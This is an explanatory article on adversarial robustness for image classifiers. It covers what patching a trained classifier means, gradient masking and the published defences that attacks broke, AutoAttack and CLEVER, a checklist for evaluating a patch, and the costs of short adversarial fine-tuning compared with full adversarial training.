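# Patching a trained classifier for adversarial robustness, and whether adversarial training counts as patching

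## What does it mean to patch a trained classifier?

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when someone deliberately alters its input. Image classifiers trained in the ordinary way have very little of it. A change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. The established remedy, adversarial training, usually means training a new model from scratch, with several times the normal computation. Patching is an attempt to avoid that computation. It starts with an existing classifier, which may already be running in a product, and changes the model or the system around it to make the classifier harder to fool.

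A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so an input is a list of 3,072 numbers. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability. Each step uses the gradient to find the direction in which the loss falls fastest. After training, the weights stay fixed, and people can copy, sell and install the classifier.

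### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for an input changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. They used optimisation to search for the smallest change r to an image x that would make the classifier assign a chosen wrong label to x + r. They found such a change for every image they tried in every network they studied. On handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits barely readable, left accuracy at 51%.

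Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including networks trained on entirely different images. Repairing a model by replacing it with a new one trained in the same way therefore brings back much the same weakness. The problem has also persisted through a decade of proposed defences, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests.

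A threat model makes "slightly" measurable by fixing the set of changes an attacker may make. Two such sets dominate the literature. The l-infinity ball of radius ε lets the attacker change every pixel value at once, each by at most ε. A common choice is ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The l2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, but lets the attacker distribute the change across the image in any way. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74. Under an l2 limit of that size, an attacker could instead turn a single black pixel fully white and leave the rest of the image alone.

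Both sets are more convenient than realistic. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) point out that computer permissions tend to be all or nothing, so an attacker who can write to an image file can usually write anything to it and has little reason to stop at eight brightness steps. They grant that the small budgets are tractable and have helped researchers understand how these systems behave. The drawback is that a robustness figure holds only for the threat model used to measure it.

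Researchers in the field commonly report two such figures. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated threat model. The gap between them can be large. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits that reached 99.2% standard accuracy but only 6.4% accuracy under a one-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

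### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by its own weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score w·x + b. A positive score means one label and a negative score the other. If an attacker adds a change δ in which no entry exceeds ε in absolute value, the score changes by w·δ. The most damaging δ sets each entry to +ε or −ε according to the sign of the matching weight, so that every entry moves the score in the same direction. The largest possible shift is therefore ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

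With a mean absolute weight of 0.01, that sum is 30.72. Multiplied by 8/255 it comes to about 0.96. Any image whose score lies closer to zero than 0.96 can end up with the wrong label, provided that no pixel runs into the end of its brightness range on the way. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel: if every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker tosses a coin for each pixel, the typical shift is only about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. This is why a classifier can shrug off heavy noise and still fail under a faint, well-chosen change. (Under an l2 limit the largest shift is ε times the Euclidean length of w.)

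Shrinking the weights alone does not make the classifier more robust. Halving w and b lowers the attacker's largest shift to 0.48, but it also halves every image's score. Robustness depends on the size of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is exactly the smallest l-infinity change that reaches the decision boundary. A repair has to raise that ratio for a great many images at once.

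The argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving each pixel by 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks, they replaced w with the gradient of the loss and took one step of size ε along its sign, which they called the fast gradient sign method. Its success persuaded them that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Later measurements count against that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced networks along straight lines through the input space and reported more bends in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The linear sum is best read as an account of how small effects can add up, not as a description of the whole shape of a deep network.

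### The inner and the outer problem

Those bends are a reason for an attacker to take several small steps and check the gradient again after each. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this. One step of it under an l-infinity limit reads:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here L is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label and α the step size. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing the pixels raises the loss fastest. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to the limit. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the ball.

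PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change available. Mądry and colleagues gathered evidence that it comes close by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart but with nearly the same loss. From this, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they conceded that some isolated, far worse input might exist.

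They then wrote adversarial training as a single objective with one problem nested in another:

minimise over θ the average, over all (x, y), of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The attacker solves the inner problem by holding the weights fixed and finding the change in S that raises the loss on an image most. The trainer solves the outer problem by holding the altered images fixed and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on them. In practice the two steps alternate: PGD attacks a batch of images, the trainer updates the weights once on the result, and PGD attacks the next batch using the new weights. Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, this kind of update lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because deep networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD only approximates the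 maximum, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

For CIFAR-10 they used seven PGD steps per batch, so each weight update took eight gradient computations instead of the one needed in ordinary training. Their larger network reached 95.2% standard accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255. Some small networks gave every image the same label after adversarial training, although ordinary training would have made them accurate. Someone hardening an existing model has to work with its current size, which may be too small.

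### What makes a change a patch

Here, patching a trained classifier means changing the model, or something around it, to remove a weakness without training a replacement. The field also uses "patch" for a kind of attack. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed a sticker that makes classifiers ignore everything around it. A network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence once the sticker was placed beside the banana.

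This sense of "patch" comes from software. The *patch* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a "repair job" that gives users the immediate solution to an identified problem, often as an insertion into compiled code. It adds that a patch is "not necessarily the best solution" and that developers often find a better one for the next release. NIST's *patching* entry specifies that the change is made to software that is already installed. The *patch* entry in FOLDOC, an online dictionary of computing, describes a "quick-and-dirty remedy". Together, these definitions give a patch four properties. It is local, takes little work to make, targets a known fault, and can be distributed to existing copies. Users would insist on a fifth property, even where dictionaries leave it out, which is that a patch does not harm other behaviour.

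Locality is the hardest of the five to carry over. A programmer can often point to the faulty lines, but each weight in a classifier affects its output on many inputs. Suppose the linear classifier above puts one image x on the wrong side of zero by 0.2. The smallest change to w that brings the score back to zero adds a multiple of x to w. The score of every other image x′ then shifts by 0.2 · (x·x′)/(x·x). Pixel values are never negative, so no score shifts in the opposite direction, and the score of an image that closely resembles x shifts by nearly 0.2. Deep networks allow more targeted changes, but their weights also affect the output on many inputs.

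The example also bears on harmlessness. Software engineers call it a regression when a repair breaks something that used to work. For a classifier, the obvious check is whether standard accuracy has fallen, but accuracy can stay the same even when the new model misclassifies some images that the old one got right.

The resources a patch requires and the way it is distributed are easier to translate from software to classifiers. A patch requires few resources if it takes a small fraction of the computing time, data and labour that went into the original training. NIST has described a patch as code that a company writes and sends out to fix "one of its previously released programs". The equivalent for a classifier might be a file of new weights, a shorter file of differences, or a small program that runs in front of the model. A full set of new weights can be easy to send, so a change to the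 entire model may still reach every copy.

A particular stop sign that a particular model misreads is a known fault in the software sense, but the existence of adversarial examples in general is a broader problem. In March 2020 CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a security note attributing the flaw to the algorithm, since training a neural network by gradient descent produces a classifier that an attacker can manipulate. CERT/CC offered no specific practical solution. It named adversarial training as the only well-tested defence, but warned that it makes attacks harder without guaranteeing safety.

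Spring and colleagues, at the same centre, observe that floating-point arithmetic also causes security bugs, but programmers know how to use it safely, so each product that uses it carelessly can be fixed individually. They knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so they knew of no corrected version for vendors to adopt. They distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which leaves the code in place but makes it harder to exploit, for instance by filtering inputs. By that standard, most changes that make a classifier more robust are mitigations, even when they change every weight. Adversarial training has some of the five properties but not others, and which ones it has depends largely on whether it starts from an existing model.

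### Four ways to change an existing model

Chen and Das (2023), in *AI Maintenance*, compare maintaining a model to maintaining a car. They describe services of increasing cost, starting with quick patching, then module replacement, partial upgrade and finally a complete rebuild. Short of a rebuild, the owner has four broad options, which differ in what they change and what the owner needs to carry them out.

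The most direct way to patch a trained classifier is to fine-tune all its weights. In adversarial fine-tuning, the owner loads the trained model and runs the min-max procedure on it for a short time. This requires training data and access to the weights, and the patch isn't local, since any weight may change. The owner hopes that starting from a trained model means solving the compute-intensive inner problem far fewer times than when training from scratch.

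An owner can also edit the operations inside the network and leave most of the weights unchanged. The edit might change the function each unit applies to its input, the layers that rescale signals between stages, or the final layer that turns internal features into labels. Some edits need no training, and others need a little. The phrase "neural patching" came into use for small changes like these. *Towards Neural Network Patching* (Kauschke and Lehmann, 2018) used a version of the phrase for adapting networks to shifting data, and *SHIELD* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020), first titled *SIENA*, applied it to defence against attacks.

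Repairing specified faults is closest to what patching means in software. The owner starts with a list of inputs that the model gets wrong, or a region of inputs on which it must behave in a certain way, and looks for a small weight change that corrects these faults while changing the model's other answers as little as possible. The linear calculation above is the simplest case. The owner can easily verify that the listed inputs are fixed, but an attacker can always try others within an l-infinity ball.

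Finally, the owner can leave the classifier unchanged and add a filter that cleans each input, a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, or a second model that takes over in difficult cases. Kauschke and Lehmann's scheme takes the last approach. A detector learns where the base network tends to err, and a small patch network learns to classify those inputs, using signals from one of the base network's inner layers. When the detector predicts an error with high confidence, the patch network gives the answer; otherwise the base network does. The base network's errors came from data that had drifted since training, such as upside-down digits, and nobody was choosing inputs to mislead the detector.

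## How can one tell whether a patched classifier is more robust?

Whatever the patching method, the evidence that it worked tends to be that robust accuracy under some attack, usually PGD, was low before the patch and is higher after it. Accuracy can rise because the patched classifier has fewer adversarial examples, or because it has as many as before but the attack no longer finds them.

The attack alone cannot distinguish these cases, because it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If it fools the classifier on 60 of 100 images, robust accuracy is at most 40%, and some of the other 40 images may have adversarial examples that the attack missed. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so nobody knows an efficient general method. The reliability of a reported figure therefore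 depends on how hard someone tried to lower it, and the first person to try is usually the one who built the patch and wants the figure to stay high.

### A staircase with no slope

Suppose the patch is a single function placed in front of the classifier:

h(x) = ceil(255x) / 255

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, used a staircase function h to show how a robustness test can go wrong. The function rounds each pixel value up to the next of 255 brightness steps. The pixels of an ordinary digital image already sit on these steps, so h changes neither the image nor standard accuracy. But the staircase is flat between steps, which makes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels zero almost everywhere. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of this gradient, so it stays where it started.

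All the adversarial examples remain after the patch. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 could shift the earlier linear classifier's score by up to 0.96. With the staircase in front, raising a pixel by 8/255 raises h by exactly eight steps, so the largest shift is still 0.96. Measured robust accuracy jumps to roughly the accuracy under faint random noise, but true robust accuracy is unchanged. An attacker can get around the patch by ignoring h when computing the gradient, or by changing each pixel by a whole step and measuring how the score changes.

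This is gradient masking, in which the defence makes gradients useless to the attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) says such defences "target weaknesses in some attacks, rather than eliminating adversarial examples".

Masking can also happen by accident. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found a published defence that ended by computing log(exp(y)). Mathematically this returns y unchanged, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable, and removing it broke the defence.

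Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to overcome the common causes of gradient masking. If a defence contains a step with no usable gradient, the attacker runs that step as normal but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a staircase function, the identity function is a good enough approximation. They called this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If the defence makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. If it runs a long loop in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes, the attacker searches over a different set of variables that avoids the loop.

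They also listed symptoms of masked gradients that a tester can look for without understanding the defence. A one-step attack should not beat an attack with many steps, and random guessing should not find adversarial examples that gradients miss. A black-box attack, which sees only the classifier's outputs, should not beat a white-box attack, which also has the weights. The attacker's success rate should rise as larger changes to the image are allowed, and reach 100% when there is no limit, since the attacker could then substitute a different picture. Failing one of these checks is stronger evidence than passing them, because a defence can pass them all and still mask its gradients.

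### The record of failed defences

Masking matters because it has been common in published defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts a run of failures that began in 2017, when Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

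One of the broken defenses, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a series of binary values. Its designers reported 50% robust accuracy from the encoding alone and 80% in combination with adversarial training. Using BPDA, Athalye and colleagues cut those figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% in the same study, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. The original results already contained a warning sign, because adversarial examples made for a different model had cut accuracy to 67%, lower than the supposedly stronger white-box attack had.

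The designers had lacked a good adaptive attack, meaning one that somebody builds after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how it works. By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an attempt at one. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen recent defences from major conferences and circumvented them all, mostly with simpler attacks than the designers had tried. They had picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, and they allowed that some of the techniques might help in another form. But the result does show that a designer's claim to have tested a defence against adaptive attacks is weak evidence of robustness.

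Tramèr and colleagues' attack on k-winners-take-all is a good example because that defence, like some patches, changes the function inside each layer. The layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at a single point is useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these jumps by averaging the gradients at 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, then took 100 steps along the averages. The attack reduced the robust accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with this defence from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and that of an adversarially trained one from 50.0% to 0.16%.

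Tramèr and colleagues had to change the attack's goal to break another of the thirteen defences, a detector that added noise to each input and rejected it if the class scores reacted abnormally. Its designers claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks. PGD had been easy to detect because it makes the classifier unusually confident in the wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image to bring its scores close to those of a real image from another class. The detector then caught at most 17% of attacks, and none once they also accounted for the noise.

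In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) conclude that most defences proposed over the past decade without a proof of robustness turned out to be flawed, and that attacks already available when the defence appeared were often enough to show it. Anyone assessing a patch that lacks such a proof should therefore start by assuming that it is probably flawed.

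### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take skill and time. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* to try to catch most inflated robustness claims without requiring either. They combined four attacks, fixed all their settings in advance, and counted an image as robust only if it survived all four.

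Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, so the tester cannot choose a bad one. It starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled.

The next component runs Auto-PGD on a different loss, because the gradient of cross-entropy can vanish. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, its logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. With logits of 10, 8 and 2, the runner-up gets a probability of about 0.12, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change any image's label, but it reduces the runner-up's probability to about e⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. Croce and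 Hein's "difference of logits ratio" (DLR) divides the gap between the top two logits by the gap between the first and the third. The ratio is 2/8 before the multiplication and 200/800 after it, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it. AutoAttack uses a version of this loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, rather than the change within the budget that gives the highest loss. It sometimes works when gradient masking makes PGD fail. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, checks the classifier's scores, and keeps the changes that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

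Three of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results, at a budget of about 8/255, show why all four are needed. The models are Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, Pang and colleagues' 2020 network, and an adversarially trained network with k-winners-take-all. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Claimed | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
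|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

A tester who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have ranked Pang and colleagues' network far above the others. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally published for 48 of the 49 models without random components, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points.

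AutoAttack became the standard test through RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs it on submitted classifiers under fixed threat models. The leaderboard excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimisation loop on every input. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard test is reliable for these. The exclusions cover plenty of patches, including the staircase, randomised smoothing and many schemes that purify the input before classifying it.

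Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to random defences by averaging 20 gradients per step and leaving out FAB. FAB's adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can undo them. Accuracy fell below the published figure in all nine cases. Purification has been harder to test. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the testing literature, Kassis and colleagues found that evaluations of diffusion-based purifiers had overstated robustness because they used faulty gradients and purified each image only once.

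AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a classifier that meets every entry rule. When Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one, the k-winners-take-all network's robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. They have since added a warning for when Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy measured by the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 percentage points. Newer designs need their own attacks. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) presents one for defences that add "dummy" classes as a safe sink for attacked images.

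### Errors in the test itself

Even the right attack can give a misleading result if it is poorly implemented. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues tested 102 attacks against nine networks. They scored each attack by how closely it matched the best result of all the attacks combined, over the whole range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, called ART. They traced such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. IBM Research's *Preparing deep learning for the real world* recommends ART to businesses, so an owner who followed this sensible advice could have got a badly inflated robustness figure.

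Training settings also matter. *Auto-ART* cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and loss weighting, so the particular model needs testing even when the method is well regarded. *Auto-ART* describes the state of reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving", and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) stresses how much results depend on the attack's configuration and implementation.

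Adaptive attacks can now apparently be automated in some cases, although Tramèr and colleagues insisted that they could not be. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues built a language-model agent that broke 75% of defences written as homework-style exercises and 13% of defences from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. These models date from early 2025, so today's agents can do at least as well. An owner without a specialist can at least have an agent attack the patched classifier, though a failed attack would be little evidence of robustness.

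### Three meanings of "attack-agnostic"

Vendors and researchers often describe a patch or a score as "attack-agnostic", which sounds like an answer to all this. The term covers three quite different things. (Some authors stretch it further: *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) applies it to benchmarks such as AutoAttack, which consists of attacks.)

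Some defences are built without adversarial examples. These usually include image filters, as well as some edits to a network's internal features, such as MeanSparse. Building a defence this way saves computation and avoids tailoring it to one attack, but doesn't show that it works. One of the nine defences from 2018 that Athalye and colleagues examined was a set of image transformations that needed no attack data, including JPEG compression and rebuilding the picture from fragments of clean images. Accuracy with the best transformation was over 60% in the designers' tests, but 0% when Athalye and colleagues attacked it.

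A tester can also compute a robustness score without running an attack. The best-known such score is CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), from Weng, Zhang and colleagues' *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). Let g(x) be the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of a rival. The label can change to the rival only if g falls to zero. Let L be the steepest slope of g anywhere near the image (its local Lipschitz constant). A change of size d then moves g by at most L·d, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out, so no change smaller than g(x)/L can change the label to that rival. For the linear classifier under an l-infinity limit, L is the sum of the absolute weights, and g(x)/L is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

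In a deep network the slope varies from point to point, and nobody can check every point. Weng and colleagues sample 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the image and record the steepest slope in each batch. They then fit a statistical distribution to those 500 maxima and use its upper end as their estimate of L.

Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". With the staircase in front of the network, every sampled slope is zero, so CLEVER gives the network a top score, as if its function were constant. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) later added BPDA to the calculation, which solves the problem when the tester knows which layer to replace. It does not help with rounding errors, which Goodfellow pointed out can flatten gradients unnoticed. CLEVER also failed on some images in the original experiments. For Inception-v3, a large image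 classifier, the estimated safe distance under an l2 limit was larger than a known adversarial change for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. For two other large networks the share was at most 4%. A high CLEVER score does not certify that a network is robust, although IBM Research lists the method under certification, alongside "patches" for trained networks.

A certificate is a proof that no change within the threat model alters the label, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. CLEVER's formula would give a certificate if its estimate of L were replaced with a proven upper bound on the slope. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy and attacks give an upper bound, and occasionally the two are close. For one network trained on handwritten digits, Croce and Hein report a certified robust accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, so the true robust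 accuracy is between those figures. The bounds will rarely be this close for patched models, because certificates tend to be very loose for networks that weren't trained to be certified. Even a tight certificate doesn't cover changes outside the threat model.

### A checklist for a patched classifier

Chen and Das recommend repeating a model's robustness checks after repairing it. The steps below start with the checks that need little compute, so that a weak patch fails early.

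1. State the threat model. Give the set of allowed changes, the budget and what the attacker knows, which should include the patch. Athalye and colleagues advise against limiting the attacker's computing time: a patch that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has not made the classifier more robust.

2. Report the unpatched baseline. Measure standard and robust accuracy before and after the patch, on the same images with the same attacks. Public leaderboards may not supply the comparison, since RobustBench, as *VanillaBench* (2026) points out, lists no ordinary models. If the patch goes on top of adversarial training, the baseline is the adversarially trained model without it.

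3. Run AutoAttack, preferably from its original code, and heed its warnings. Use enough images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used 1,024, a common sort of economy, but at 50% robust accuracy a sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. On the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images it is about one.

4. Run black-box attacks with more queries and restarts than AutoAttack allows. Attack the patched model directly as well as copying adversarial examples from another model. Copied examples usually succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues, so they can seldom disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

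5. Run an adaptive attack on the complete system, preferably by someone who did not design the patch. Start with plain gradient descent and a loss that suits the defence, and add complications only when that fails. If the designer then changes the patch, the attacker has to start again with the new version.

6. Test other threat models: larger budgets, an l2 limit if the patch targeted l-infinity, and changes such as rotation or blur that no such limit describes. Adversarial training itself transfers poorly from one threat model to another, so a patch may well fail here. The owner then knows which attacks it leaves open.

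## Can a short adversarial fine-tuning replace training from scratch?

Adversarial fine-tuning makes an existing classifier more robust with a few epochs (passes through the training images) of adversarial training. How well this works depends heavily on the starting model. A classifier that already resists one type of attack can usually learn to resist another within one to three epochs. A classifier trained in the ordinary way can gain much of the robustness of full adversarial training, but it often loses more standard accuracy, and training can fail outright if the attack starts at full strength.

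### What a short run saves

With ten-step PGD, each batch takes eleven forward-and-backward passes through the network (ten for the attack and one for the weight update), against one in ordinary training. Multiplying epochs by passes per batch gives a rough cost for each kind of run:

- ordinary training for 200 epochs: 200 × 1 = 200
- adversarial training from scratch for 200 epochs: 200 × 11 = 2,200
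- adversarial fine-tuning for 10 epochs: 10 × 11 = 110

Fine-tuning an existing model takes a twentieth of the compute of adversarial training from scratch, and about half the compute of the model's original training. Training the ordinary model first brings the total to 310, still about a seventh of the 2,200 needed from scratch. Most of the saving comes from running fewer epochs. Weakening the attack from ten steps to seven would only reduce the compute for full adversarial training from 2,200 to 1,600.

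Measured times show a smaller gap between ordinary and adversarial training. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma timed both on the same two graphics processors, using CIFAR-10 and a large network, WideResNet-28x10. Ordinary training took 2.2 hours for 155 epochs, and adversarial training with ten-step PGD took 14.7 hours. That is 6.7 times as long rather than eleven, probably because some work, such as loading the images, happens once per batch however long the attack is. At the measured adversarial training speed, ten epochs would take about 57 minutes.

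### Ten epochs with a slow start and a fast decay

The best-known claim that ten epochs are enough comes from Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*. They started from the known problem that, during long adversarial training, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images, but its robust accuracy on test images peaks early and then falls. They suspected that the cause was the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Adversarial training usually holds it constant for many epochs at a time, and they thought this gave the network time to memorise the surroundings of each training image.

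To test this, they fine-tuned the same pretrained network with six learning-rate schedules that differed only in the interval before each halving of the rate. Longer intervals raised robust accuracy on the training images but lowered both standard and robust accuracy on the test images.

Their final recipe is a ten-epoch learning-rate schedule they call "slow start, fast decay". The rate starts low so that the first adversarial batches don't erase what the network has learned about ordinary images. It rises smoothly over a few epochs, then drops quickly before the network overfits. They compared this recipe with full adversarial training on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (similar small images in 100 classes) and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The attack budget was 8/255 for the two CIFAR sets and 2/255 for ImageNet.

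| Data | Training | Network | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Full | WideResNet-32x10 | 87.25 | 45.84 | 5,418 min |
| CIFAR-10 | Ten epochs | WideResNet-28x10 | 88.15 | 51.7 | 486 min |
| CIFAR-100 | Full | WideResNet-28x10 | 62 | 20.5 | about 5,000 min |
| CIFAR-100 | Ten epochs | WideResNet-28x10 | 68.15 | 23.29 | 486 min |
| ImageNet | Full | ResNet50 | 68.0 | 45.0 | about 280 h |
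| ImageNet | Ten epochs | ResNet50 | 69.5 | 43.0 | 32 h |

Taken at face value, the short fine-tuning run beat full training on both CIFAR sets and roughly matched it on ImageNet, in about a tenth of the time. The CIFAR-10 comparison uses two different networks, but the fully trained one is deeper, which should have helped it if anything. The CIFAR-100 rows use the same network for both methods, and fine-tuning won there too.

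Jeddi and colleagues list about 750 minutes for ordinary training of WideResNet-28x10 on CIFAR-100, so their 486 minutes for adversarial fine-tuning appear to leave out the pretraining. Someone without a trained model would therefore need about 1,240 minutes in total, which is a quarter of the time for adversarial training from scratch rather than a tenth.

The robust accuracies are harder to correct because they all come from PGD with 20 steps, a weaker test than AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2021) caution in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* that the result rests on a single run of PGD. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by three percentage points. A similar drop would leave the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network ahead of full training, but we can't tell from the published figures whether its drop would be similar.

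Part of fine-tuning's advantage may also come from a weak baseline. If long adversarial training overfits, stopping it earlier could make the baseline stronger. When Gupta and colleagues stopped it early, robust accuracy rose from 48.5% to 49.2% and training time fell from 14.7 hours to 10.9.

Jeddi and colleagues also repeated the ImageNet run with a ResNet50 whose ordinary training had used roughly a billion extra images. After the same ten epochs, it reached 74.5% standard accuracy and 50.5% under PGD, 5 and 7.5 points higher than the plain ResNet50. The fine-tuning did not use the extra images, so an expensive model that someone trained for other reasons may be a better candidate for hardening than one the owner could train themselves.

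### Runs that failed

Gupta and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about starting from a finished model. To see how useful the early attacks in adversarial training are, they first trained a network adversarially for 200 epochs, then tested the finished network on adversarial examples built against its weights at earlier epochs. It misclassified examples from the early epochs hardly more often than unaltered images. If those early attacks contribute so little to the final network, ordinary images could replace them and save computation.

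They therefore trained networks on ordinary images and switched to adversarial ones partway through. The full run lasted 155 epochs, and the learning rate fell by a factor of ten after epochs 100, 105 and 150. Switching between epochs 55 and 85 gave results at least as good as training on adversarial images throughout. Switching at epoch 102 or 120, after the learning rate had started to fall, lowered both standard and robust accuracy. They concluded that a fully converged ordinary model is a poor starting point for adversarial training.

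Their method automatically switches to adversarial training once the training loss has levelled off, but before the learning rate drops. On CIFAR-10, this reached 87.9% standard accuracy and 49.7% under ten-step PGD in 7.8 hours, compared with 86.8% and 48.5% in 14.7 hours for full adversarial training. Stopping early cut the time to 4.1 hours and raised accuracy under PGD to 53.6%. This makes adversarial training faster for someone who controls the whole run, but someone who receives a finished classifier gets it after the point where the method switches.

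However, the late switches don't separate the effect of convergence from that of the learning rate. By epoch 102, the network had converged further and the learning rate was ten times lower; by epoch 120, the rate was a hundred times lower. A low learning rate makes it hard for a network to adapt to a new kind of image, whatever its starting weights. Jeddi and colleagues also started with a fully trained network, but they raised the learning rate after fine-tuning began. The two results are compatible if the low learning rate caused much of the damage from switching late.

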